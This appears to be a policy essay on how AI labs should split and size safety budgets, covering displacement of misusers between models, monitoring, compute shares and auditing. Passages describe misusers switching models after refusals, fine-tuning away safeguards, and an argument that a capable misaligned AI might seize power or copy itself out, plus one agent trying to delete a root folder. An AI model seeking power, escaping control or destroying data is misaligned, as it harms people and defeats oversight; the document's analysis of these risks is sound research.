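When better tools let a lab handle threat A with less effort, it can move the effort it saves to threat B. This reasoning leaves out any effect that work on A has on B. Attackers blocked at A may turn to B, and some work against A makes B more dangerous, while other work reduces both threats.

### Card fraud after the chip

Displacement is the movement of attackers from a protected target or method to a less protected one. Payment cards are a well-measured case. Chip cards are hard to counterfeit, but the chip doesn't protect purchases made online or by phone, where the buyer gives only the card's details. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) compared four countries that had introduced chips.

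In the United Kingdom, annual losses from counterfeit cards had fallen to £47.6 million by 2010 and were down to £24.2 million in 2017. Remote purchases accounted for £409.4 million of losses in 2017, nearly three quarters of all card fraud. Total card fraud rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017, but people also spent more by card, and fraud per £100 spent fell slightly, from 7.4p to 7.0p.

In the United States, shops and banks began moving to chip cards in earnest in October 2015. Between 2015 and 2016, in-person card fraud fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 spent, while remote card fraud rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents. At 2016 levels of spending, the fall saved about $0.9 billion and the rise cost about $0.8 billion, based on King's totals. If chips caused the whole rise, the added remote fraud cancelled almost nine tenths of the saving.

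Later work on debit cards makes that doubtful. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that remote fraud on the largest networks rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the change and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. The rate was already rising, so chips can't explain all of the increase. Criminals also had little reason to switch to remote fraud, because they could still copy a card's magnetic stripe and US shops did not require a PIN. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found that counterfeit fraud on those networks had not declined. Many American firms also had tools against remote fraud by 2015, which was less true of firms in countries that switched in the early 2000s. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, reported that remote fraud rates kept rising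 from 2021 to 2023.

In Australia, criminals exploited a gap in the same defence. Shops faced deadlines for accepting chips in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016. Counterfeit fraud rose after the shops' deadlines because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines, and it fell sharply in 2017. France later reduced remote fraud by adding identity checks to online purchases. Protecting both the original target and its substitute can therefore work, but the defender has to pay for both.

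### How much crime usually moves

Most crime prevention does not simply push crime elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in particular situations. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. About 26% of the checks found signs that crime had moved elsewhere, and 27% found that crime against unprotected targets had fallen too. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

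Crime can fall at unprotected targets because offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches. A fraudster banned by one AI company might also avoid its rivals, believing that they have been warned. But only 14% of the checks looked for offenders switching to a different target, which is probably the most important kind of displacement for AI. Displacement is likely to be greater among AI misusers than among burglars, because someone whose request a chatbot refuses can paste it into another one within seconds, while a burglar has to get to know a new neighbourhood.

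Suppose a safeguard prevents an amount of harm G on one lab's model. A share d of that harm would move to another model if the replacement were equally useful, and h is how harmful the replacement is compared with the original. The net benefit to society is

G(1 − dh)

If G is 100, d is 60% and h is 80%, the safeguard prevents 52 units of harm. The benefit disappears if everyone moves to an equally useful model. The safeguard can even increase harm if the move makes people harder to catch, for example because nobody monitors the other model.

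### Misusers who change models

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The user also described a wider operation that had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers.

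The refusal did not stop the campaign, which the staff may have planned with another model or without one. The campaign still had little visible effect. On one YouTube channel that OpenAI found, no video had more than four views. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the platforms' defences may have limited the harm more than the model's refusal did.

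OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding misusers who appeared to use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes one such group, which used ChatGPT to research phishing software that it wanted to run on DeepSeek. Combining models this way doesn't prove that safeguards drove people from one to another, but someone who already uses several can easily switch when one refuses.

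Attackers may also move between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyberattacks that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic reports finding none that used Fable or Mythos, which have extra safeguards against harmful hacking. The safeguards may have prevented attacks, but attackers may also have chosen a less protected model, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

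Banning a user can come too late if they have already used the AI to build something that works without the AI. Anthropic says a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so closing the account did not affect it (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

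### What one lab's safeguards are worth

People who want to misuse AI can turn to models with downloadable weights, which no company can switch off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have trained thousands of versions of such models to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. Downloading a ready-made version takes much less skill, though. The same report warns that attackers may also use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

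A safeguard on a closed model is most valuable while open models are behind. Suppose an equally capable open model will appear in six months, and a safeguard on a lab's new model prevents 10 units of harm a month until then. Installing it at launch prevents 60 units, and a two-month delay reduces that to 40. Once the open model appears, the safeguard still stops people who won't bother to switch, but not a determined group. This favours protecting the newest model early over improving safeguards on capabilities that anyone can already download.

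Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some safeguards would effectively reduce risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is nearly true for a capable attacker with a good substitute, but too strong when the alternatives are worse or some misusers don't look for them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writes that the company's policy has always allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers don't make similar ones. OpenAI has a similar exception. Such exceptions can make sense for one lab but be harmful if every lab uses them, because each lab's safeguards are worth more when other labs keep theirs.

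A lab can also protect the people and systems that misusers would attack. Shah and colleagues call this societal readiness, and suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences so that severe harm is difficult to cause even with AI's help. If a lab finds a flaw in a power company's software and the company repairs it, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they have. This work should therefore get a larger share of the effort against misuse as open models catch up.

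### When a more obedient model is more dangerous

Attackers cause displacement by changing their behaviour. Conflict between threats can arise even when nobody changes their behaviour, if a safety technique also helps a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this may be true of alignment, which they define roughly as making an AI try to do what its designers or users want. Their argument about future AGI has four main premises:

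1. A very capable AI with unintended goals might take control from people, because power helps with almost any goal.
2. An aligned AI pursues the goals of the people who control it, and some people have terrible goals.
3. Someone planning a catastrophe needs an AI that reliably carries out their instructions, which a misaligned one would not do.
4. People with bad intentions can use the same alignment techniques as people with good ones.

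If all four are true, alignment work makes a takeover by AI less likely but a catastrophe caused by people using AI more likely.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the first premise. An AI might lose more than it gained by seeking extreme power, or it might act on a collection of learned habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They think these possibilities could lower the risk but don't remove it. An AI that could easily overpower people would lose little by doing so, and learned habits can include seeking power.

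Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support the fourth premise with evidence from current methods. Human feedback, AI feedback and representation engineering control behaviour in general, so someone who has the weights can use these methods to make a model harmful. A small amount of extra training can also undo a model's training to refuse. Labs train models to be harmless too, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model that wasn't trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous to begin with.

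They don't think the trade-off is inevitable. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not aligned enough to carry out a long malicious plan. It might serve everyone's interests instead of one group's, or have limited goals that give it less reason to seek power. It might also keep a fixed set of good values when its controllers' wishes change, although such an AI could be harder to correct if the values were wrong. They warn that, in practice, someone with access to the weights could retrain even an AI that started out serving everyone. They conclude that the size of the trade-off is an empirical question, and that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always makes misuse somewhat easier.

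They favour research that is less likely to give people finer control over a model. One candidate is robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. Another is AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to limit the harm that even a misaligned model can do. They also recommend measures outside the model, such as independent risk assessments, checks on customers' identities and less racing between developers. Most of these would lower the risks of both misalignment and misuse. They want alignment papers to assess how malicious people could use each new technique.

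The argument that better alignment makes AI more useful to criminals is stronger for alignment as a whole than for the next year of alignment work. A completely uncontrollable AI would be useless to a criminal, but current models are already controllable enough for the hackers in Anthropic's report, who had AI agents carry out much of their intrusions. Slightly better alignment may therefore add little to that kind of misuse. It could add more to long, complicated projects if unreliable models now hold them back. Nobody has measured either effect, so a lab should estimate them for each technique instead of applying one penalty to all alignment research.

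The conflict also affects how much a lab should spend on security. Suppose a new alignment technique raises the harm a thief could do with a stolen model from 100 to 150. Security work that lowers the chance of theft from 10% to 5% would then reduce expected harm by 7.5, up from 5 before the technique.

### Measures that work against several threats

Securing a model's weights prevents a thief from removing its safeguards and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the lab. Work that protects a lab's commercial secrets can also reduce misuse. One example is preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models copied this way without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

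Monitoring can protect against many threats at once. A single team at Anthropic investigates cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, and many of these investigations use the same skills. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. A better way to detect fake accounts could expose scammers as well as a rival copying the model. But a lab can't monitor a copy of its model that someone else is running, so it still needs to secure the weights.

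To compare such measures, a lab has to add up what each one does to every threat. Let xⱼ be the effort spent on measure j, and let fᵢ be the fraction of threat i's original loss Eᵢ that remains, which can now depend on every measure. The marginal return on measure j is

−(E₁ ∂f₁/∂xⱼ + E₂ ∂f₂/∂xⱼ + … + Eₙ ∂fₙ/∂xⱼ)

where ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ is how fast fᵢ changes as effort on measure j rises while the other efforts stay the same. In the best split, this total is the same for every measure that gets some effort, and no higher for any measure that gets none. The earlier equal-returns rule is the special case in which each measure affects one threat. If a measure makes some threat worse, that threat's contribution is negative.

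The table gives invented returns, in millions of dollars of expected loss prevented, from the first unit of effort on four measures.

| Measure | Theft | Weapons misuse | Misalignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening servers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Training the model to refuse | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Training the model to follow instructions | 0 | −2 | 7 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The lab should fund monitoring first, even though it is not the best measure against any one of the three threats. Training the model to follow instructions has the largest benefit against a single threat but the lowest total benefit across all three, because it makes weapons misuse easier.

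A lab that gives each threat its own manager and budget can overlook how protection against one threat affects the others. Suppose three threats each have an expected loss of 100, and each manager has 10 units of effort. Each unit put into specialised tools removes about 5% of the remaining loss from one threat, and each unit put into monitoring removes about 3% from all three. If every manager puts all 10 units into specialised tools, each threat's expected loss falls to 100 × exp(−0.5), or about 61. If they all put their units into monitoring instead, each loss falls to 100 × exp(−0.9), or about 41.

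Yet a manager who cares only about one threat will prefer the specialised tool, because it removes 5% of that threat's loss and monitoring removes only 3%. Economists have studied this free-riding problem among separate defenders, but here it arises inside one company. The lab can avoid it by paying for shared measures from a central budget. In this example, monitoring would be the better choice for the lab as long as each unit removed more than about 1.7% of each loss, a third of what the specialised tool removes from one.

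The same result holds if one attacker will choose among the three threats, since monitoring lowers the largest remaining loss as well as the total. But relying on monitoring alone would be risky, because if it failed, the lab would be exposed to all three threats at once. A lab should also recalculate the returns as it spends. After 10 units of monitoring, each loss has fallen to about 74, and the first unit of a specialised tool saves about 3.7 instead of 5.

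### Safety work that improves capability

Safety work such as alignment can increase other risks when it also makes a model more useful, because a company may then release the model sooner, sell it more widely or give it more authority. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also mention that a technique that works well but not reliably enough could make people careless.

Suppose a technique directly lowers expected loss by 10 but also brings the lab's next model forward by two months. If each month of earlier release adds 3 to expected loss, the technique lowers it by only 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 overall. A project that lowers expected loss by 6 without speeding anything up would then be better. But if a rival is about to release an equally capable model anyway, each month might add only 1.5, and the first technique would be better, with a net reduction of 7. The ranking changes when each month adds 2, so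 two people who agree about how well both options work can still disagree about which to fund, because they disagree about how much harm earlier release does.

More capable models can also reduce harm. They may make fewer mistakes or find more software flaws before attackers do. A lab should subtract these benefits from the harm it expects from earlier release, and the benefits could even outweigh the harm.

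Commercial value also affects who should pay. If there is an 80% chance that the product team would develop the first technique just as soon without safety funding, that funding has only a 20% chance of changing the outcome, and its expected return is 20% of 7, or 1.4. The second project has no commercial use, so nobody else is likely to fund it, and its return stays close to 6. The safety budget should therefore go to the second project, even though the first would reduce risk more.

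## Whether the total budget should be taken as given

Moving money between safety projects achieves little if the whole budget is far too small. Managers can change the total as well as the split. The two decisions affect each other, because a lab with a larger budget can fund work on threats that a lab with a smaller one ignores.

### What labs have disclosed

Anthropic estimates that safety accounted for 6% of its research and development compute in the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. AI-driven research used about 12% that week, EconoTimes reports. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic publishes such figures partly because compute is one of the easiest inputs for an outsider to check. Outsiders have not checked these figures yet, but Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development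 inside frontier labs* to give independent evaluators the access to do so.

The 6% figure is a share of compute, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's whole safety effort. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A lab could have a large share of its researchers working on safety and still report that safety uses a small share of its compute.

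The safety share is also a share of research compute, not of all compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. If all the rest went to research, safety took roughly 4% of the total. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that total at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so safety compute may have cost about $400 million. This estimate is rough because the safety share covers a single week.

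In 2023, OpenAI promised a much larger share. Over four years, it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this work in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received the promised amount.

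Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, its value would have shrunk quickly relative to the company's other work, because it covered only compute secured by 2023. Anthropic's compute spending, for example, rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year in late 2026. A fifth of its 2023 spending would be about 0.2% of a year's spending at the later rate.

### Why a company may spend too little

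In the three-threat example, the lab had 30 units of effort, and one more unit would have prevented a loss of 1.65. Suppose a unit of effort costs the same as one unit of loss. A lab that bears all the losses should then keep spending past 30 units until the last unit prevents a loss of 1. If it bears half of every loss, it will stop when the last unit prevents a loss of 2, because only half of that benefits the lab.

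| Share of the losses that the lab bears | Total effort it chooses | Effort on A | Effort on B | Effort on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.0 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| Half | 24.2 | 16.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| A fifth | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

A lab that bears a fifth of the losses spends less than a sixth of the right amount and stops working on B.

In practice, a lab bears more of some losses than of others. Suppose A is theft of the lab's own trade secrets, and the lab bears the whole loss. B is a weapon that someone makes with the model's help, and the lab bears a tenth of the loss. The lab will spend 23 units on A and nothing on B, although 22 units on B would cut the expected loss from 60 to 20. Its budget is about half the right size, and all of it goes to one threat. A manager who can't raise the budget could still do some good by moving part of it to B.

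Besides preventing losses, safety work may give a company a reputation that attracts customers and staff, so the company can have commercial reasons to spend more than these figures suggest. But it gains that reputation only from work that outsiders notice.

### Five labs facing the same disaster

The problem gets worse when several labs can each reduce the same danger. Suppose a disaster would cost each of five identical labs $100 million and the public $4.5 billion. A unit of effort costs $1 million. If the level of protection is F, the chance of the disaster is exp(−F/10). The table gives the effort that follows from Varian's model. The last column adds losses to the public, which Varian leaves out.

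| How efforts combine | Labs choose separately | Best for the five labs together | Best for labs and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 23 units in total, 10% chance of disaster | 39 in total, 2% | 62 in total, 0.2% |
| Weakest link | At most 23 units each, 10% | 23 each, 10% | 46 each, 1% |

Under the sum rule, each lab considers only its own $100 million. Once the labs have put in 23 units between them, another unit would save any one lab less than it costs, so nobody adds it. Ten labs would still stop at 23, although the best total for them would rise to 46. Varian also shows that the lab that ends up doing all the work may not be the one that could do it most cheaply.

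These results also hold under the best-shot rule, which may better describe published safety research. Varian finds that if one party can commit before the others, total effort stays the same or falls. For example, a lab that announces early that it will do little safety research may leave its rivals to do more.

Under the weakest-link rule, identical labs have no reason to free ride, because a lab that cuts its effort lowers everyone's protection, including its own. But any common level of effort from 0 to 23 is stable, because no lab gains by doing more than the rest. If the labs choose in turn and can see each other's choices, they reach the highest of these levels. An early public commitment by one lab can therefore help under this rule, whereas under the sum rule it may only help that lab avoid work.

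The weakest-link rule gives poor results when labs differ. If one of the five labs would lose only $20 million in a disaster, it stops at 6.9 units, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. The other four then gain nothing from doing more than 6.9. With more labs, it is more likely that one has high costs or little to lose. Varian finds that systems become less reliable as the number of parties grows. This matters most for misuse, where the weakest-link rule roughly applies.

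The two rules also call for different remedies. Under the sum rule, a government could make the lab with the lowest costs pay for everybody's losses. With $5 billion at stake instead of $100 million, that lab would choose 62 units. Under the weakest-link rule, Varian finds that this kind of liability is generally not enough. Courts should instead set a standard of care, here 46 units, and make a lab pay only if it falls below that standard. Both remedies assume that the lab can afford to pay, which is doubtful for a catastrophe.

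### What developers of AI agents put first

Interviews at one company suggest that commercial incentives affect how a safety budget is divided as well as its size. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with AI agents. Each developer ranked five risks and explained the order. Fourteen cared about whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 about whether users would trust and adopt it, and 12 about failures once it was in use. Broader harms, such as job losses, got less attention. One developer put off addressing the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map".

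In explaining what held safety work back, 22 developers mentioned the engineering cost, 12 mentioned that safeguards made the agent less useful, and 15 said that part of the risk belonged to another team or lay outside their job. For example, one product relied on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability that the other team did not consider a priority, so the developer had to work around it. Free riding of the kind Varian describes can therefore happen between teams in one firm.

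The study probably overstates how much developers favour risks close to the product, because they ranked only risks they had already rated as relevant to it. All of them also worked for the same company. Many product risks are serious. For example, a security team caught one agent trying to delete a computer's root folder. In the interviews, eleven developers ranked risks partly by whether ignoring them would break a regulation, which suggests that a legal requirement can change priorities by turning a harm to outsiders into a risk to the product.

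### When outside money replaces a company's own

Charities and governments could add to what companies spend on safety, but companies might respond by spending less. Suppose a lab spends on safety until another dollar there would earn it no more than a dollar spent on capability, and this pays for 10 units of work on stopping its agents from taking harmful actions. If a charity then pays for 3 of those units, which the lab would have funded anyway, the lab needs to fund only 7 and can use the savings to build more capable models.

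OpenAI's costly halt to some of its training and research after the break-in at Hugging Face shows how strong a company's own motives to improve security can become. If a charity had offered in late August to pay for the new security measures, it would mostly have saved OpenAI money.

A year earlier, the same offer might have achieved much more. OpenAI had not yet spent enough to prevent the break-in, which suggests its commercial incentives were too weak until something went wrong. Outside funders can therefore do more good by paying for work before a company sees the need for it.

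The argument also assumes that outside work is a perfect substitute for the company's own. An independent test of a lab's model is valuable partly because the lab did not run it. If a charity publishes a new safeguard, labs that spend almost nothing on safety can use it too. And a company that can't hire enough specialists may be unable to do the work at any price, so a charity that trains more of them adds to the total.

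Nobody has measured how much labs cut their own safety spending when outside funding rises. If a lab cuts 80 cents for every outside dollar, a $1 million grant adds $200,000 of safety work. If it cuts 20 cents, the same grant adds $800,000. Outside money, like a lab's own safety budget, is least likely to replace other spending when it funds work with little commercial value.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

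A government could also require labs to spend more on safety, in which case something else has to shrink. Gan's model asks what that should be. A regulator directs one lab that is developing AI able to do AI research itself. It works as follows:

1. **The split.** At each moment the lab gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers, with x + s + i = 1. At "full speed" these shares are 50%, 5% and 45%.
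2. **Capability.** The period begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends, after 18 months at full speed, when AI beats top experts at almost all mental work. The pace of progress depends on the square root of research compute. Halving the research share delays the end by only 4.1 months, because the lab's compute doubles every six months.
3. **Safety knowledge.** Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth.
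4. **Danger.** The chance per month of permanently losing control of AI is [h + k × pace] × exp(−S). Here h is the danger of having models at the current level, and k is the danger of each step to a higher one. Both can change as capability rises.
5. **The regulator's choice.** Adding up the monthly danger gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). The regulator makes this as small as possible, but can't cost customers more than a set amount of service or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

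Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new capability levels. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level, although the lab also spends longer at each level. In Gan's main case, moving a unit of compute from capability research to safety lowers H 25% more than moving a unit from customers does.

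But slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when capability research ends. Which source does less harm therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use.

| Customers' share of compute after the end | Fall in H per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | Fall in H, if capability research does |
|---|---|---|
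| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of extra safety compute when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute. Above that share, customers lose so much from each month of delay that the extra safety compute should come from them. Below it, some should also come from capability research.

The threshold also depends on the starting split. Gan finds that if capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, taking safety compute from it sacrifices less than the alternative, even when customers can use everything it frees. By Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that was capability research, then under the model, Anthropic should take safety compute from there.

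### Spending early

Gan also finds that safety should get more compute relative to customers at the beginning than later. Knowledge gained early is more useful because it reduces all the danger still to come, and little danger remains near the end. A given share of compute also becomes more valuable to customers as models improve and the lab gets more chips. In the main case, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10% a month.

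Some economic models of growth instead support spending more later, because a richer society gains less from extra consumption and can spend more on survival. Gan's result requires assuming that a lost unit of service matters equally at every date, that danger ends once the last level of capability is reached, and that safety learning depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount. If doubling a lab's chips also sped up its safety research, the case for spending early would be weaker.

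Suppose the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Concentrating safety spending early, without cutting capability research, then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. In both cases H falls by almost half. Under the rules Gan tested, cutting capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

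These figures come from an assumed scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that pausing for a year at the start would lower the figure to 40%. If safety research were much less productive, the extra compute would achieve much less. The comparison between the two sources of compute is the most useful part of the model, but it also depends on the assumptions. Taking compute from capability research lowers H by more than taking it from customers only if safety research is at least about a sixth as productive as assumed.

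### Proposals for a minimum share

Several proposals would set a minimum for safety by law or public commitment. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that labs might have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise if the scheme worked. At that starting level, a lab that secretly used all of its safety compute for capability research would do little harm. The proposal is tentative and aims mainly to slow AI development.

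ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would require 25% only when models reach a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. The figure comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of construction costs. This is weak support, since the share that suits one industry doesn't show what another unit of compute would achieve in a different one. IFP, a US think tank, sets no fixed share. It would encourage labs to move compute and talent to customers or safety only after automated AI research passed a danger threshold.

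These percentages are hard to compare with Anthropic's 6%, which is closer to 4% as a share of all compute. A 25% minimum would therefore mean roughly a sixfold increase, and a lab might not have enough researchers to use the extra compute well. It could meet the minimum by running very large experiments from which it learns little, while neglecting safety work that needs people more than chips. Including talent in the minimum, as IFP does, deals with part of this problem but makes the rule harder to check.

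Gan's results give some support to a fixed share, because committing to one before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside in most of the cases tested. The exception is when safety work also speeds up capability, and this overlap also makes a minimum share hard to enforce.

### How auditors could check

The AI Futures Project would make labs publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute, which would avoid the need to separate safety from capability research. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. But a lab might then avoid testing its newest methods because it would have to reveal them, which could make the safety research less relevant. To reduce this problem, auditors could let labs withhold some details.

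Dean and Larsen would instead have labs classify the work and auditors check the results. A lab would log every job on its chips, with its owner, purpose and data, and then sort the jobs with the help of AI. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capability work, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example, capability research starts with 64% of compute and other research with 4%. After a shift away from capability research, the shares are 19% and 11%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers.

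The logs have to cover all of a lab's compute, because a lab could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if labs tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their first example. Auditors could then confirm a large shift away from capability research more easily than a small increase in safety work.

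Much research advances both safety and capabilities, which makes it hard to classify. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count unclear cases as capability research. This makes cheating harder and would push labs towards safety work with little commercial value, which they otherwise tend to neglect. But it could also discourage useful alignment work that also makes models better products.

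### When a minimum is too low

A low minimum on each lab's safety work may not raise the total. In the five-lab example under the sum rule, suppose one lab cares slightly more about safety than the others and does all 23 units of work. If a regulator then makes every lab do at least 2 units, the other four provide 8 between them, so the first lab cuts its work to 15 and the total stays at 23. The total rises only if the minimum is above 4.6 units per lab.

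Under the weakest-link rule, even a low minimum for safety work can help if it requires more than the most careless lab already does. If that lab does 6.9 units, a minimum of 10 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 37%, as long as the minimum covers every lab whose model attackers could use.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* finds that a weak rule can make a product less safe when it applies only to the firm that adapts the model. A minimum share for frontier labs avoids this problem because it applies to the original developer, but a rule that covers only deployers would not.

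### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates the total from how much people value avoiding the danger. Governments often value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones also notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the country gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His models generally support spending at least 1% of national output each year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

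For the United States, 1% would be about $300 billion a year. That is more than seven times Anthropic's total compute spending at its late 2026 rate, and nearly 200 times the rough estimate for its safety compute. One company's compute is only a small part of what a country could spend on the problem, but other labs' budgets are unlikely to close a gap this large.

Whether the money would be well spent depends on how much it lowers the risk. A budget of $300 billion a year costs about $900 per person, or $9,000 over ten years. At $10 million per death prevented, the programme is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%. However, there may not be enough trained people or good projects to use that much money, and the last $100 billion could achieve far less than the first. Jones's figure therefore supports increasing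 spending from its present level more strongly than it supports spending 1% of GDP immediately.

Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on the chips used for AI should pay for safety research. Such a tax would not give labs a stronger reason to make their own models safe, since a careful lab and a careless one with the same chips would pay the same. But a public body could spend the revenue on threats that labs neglect because other people bear most of the harm.

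## What evidence would allow a rational ranking

If a government taxed AI chips to pay for safety research, the officials allocating the money would face the same problem as a lab with one unassigned team and would need the same information about each threat.

### Five quantities for each threat

A full calculation needs five quantities for every threat:

- **Baseline frequency:** how often the harm would happen with no further effort.
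- **Size of loss:** how much damage it would do each time, including damage to people outside the company.
- **Response curve:** how far each further unit of effort would lower the risk.
- **Overlap:** which measures also reduce or increase other threats, and which losses would happen together.
- **Attackers' response:** whether attackers who meet a safeguard give up, try harder or go elsewhere.

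The table gives a rough picture of how much anyone knows about five threats.

| Threat | Baseline frequency | Size of loss | Response curve | Overlap | Attackers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car crashes | Measured | Measured | Partly measurable | Small | Not relevant |
| Scams that use a chatbot | Partly visible in logs | Roughly known | Measurable within months | Some | Partly visible |
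| Theft of model weights | Unknown, since a theft may go unnoticed | Very uncertain | Partly testable | Large, since a thief can remove safeguards | Mostly guesswork |
| Biological misuse | Only an upper limit | From a few deaths to millions | Partly testable | Large | Mostly guesswork |
| Misalignment | Unknown | No clear limit | Known only for faults that tests can score | Large | Depends on the model |

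Some of the best data on any AI risk comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities and has plenty of evidence about how often they crash. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

Waymo's crash record provides much less evidence about what another dollar of safety work would achieve. Suppose Waymo's cars have one injury crash per million miles, and the company splits 270 million miles equally between its old software and a new version. It would expect about 135 crashes with the old version. By a standard calculation, it could reliably detect an improvement only if the new version had at least 31% fewer crashes. Most single improvements are probably smaller than that, so even Waymo has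 to rely partly on simulations and engineering judgment to decide what to work on next.

A lab can't measure how often biological attacks succeed by letting people attempt them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the lack of such attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their frequency. But that limit comes from years when AI was less capable, and it doesn't show which safeguard would lower the risk most.

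### What specialists think $10 million would buy

Where there are no records, a planner can ask specialists. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The 53 who took part rated only the areas they knew. They said how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

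- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score of up to 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings. These five came top:

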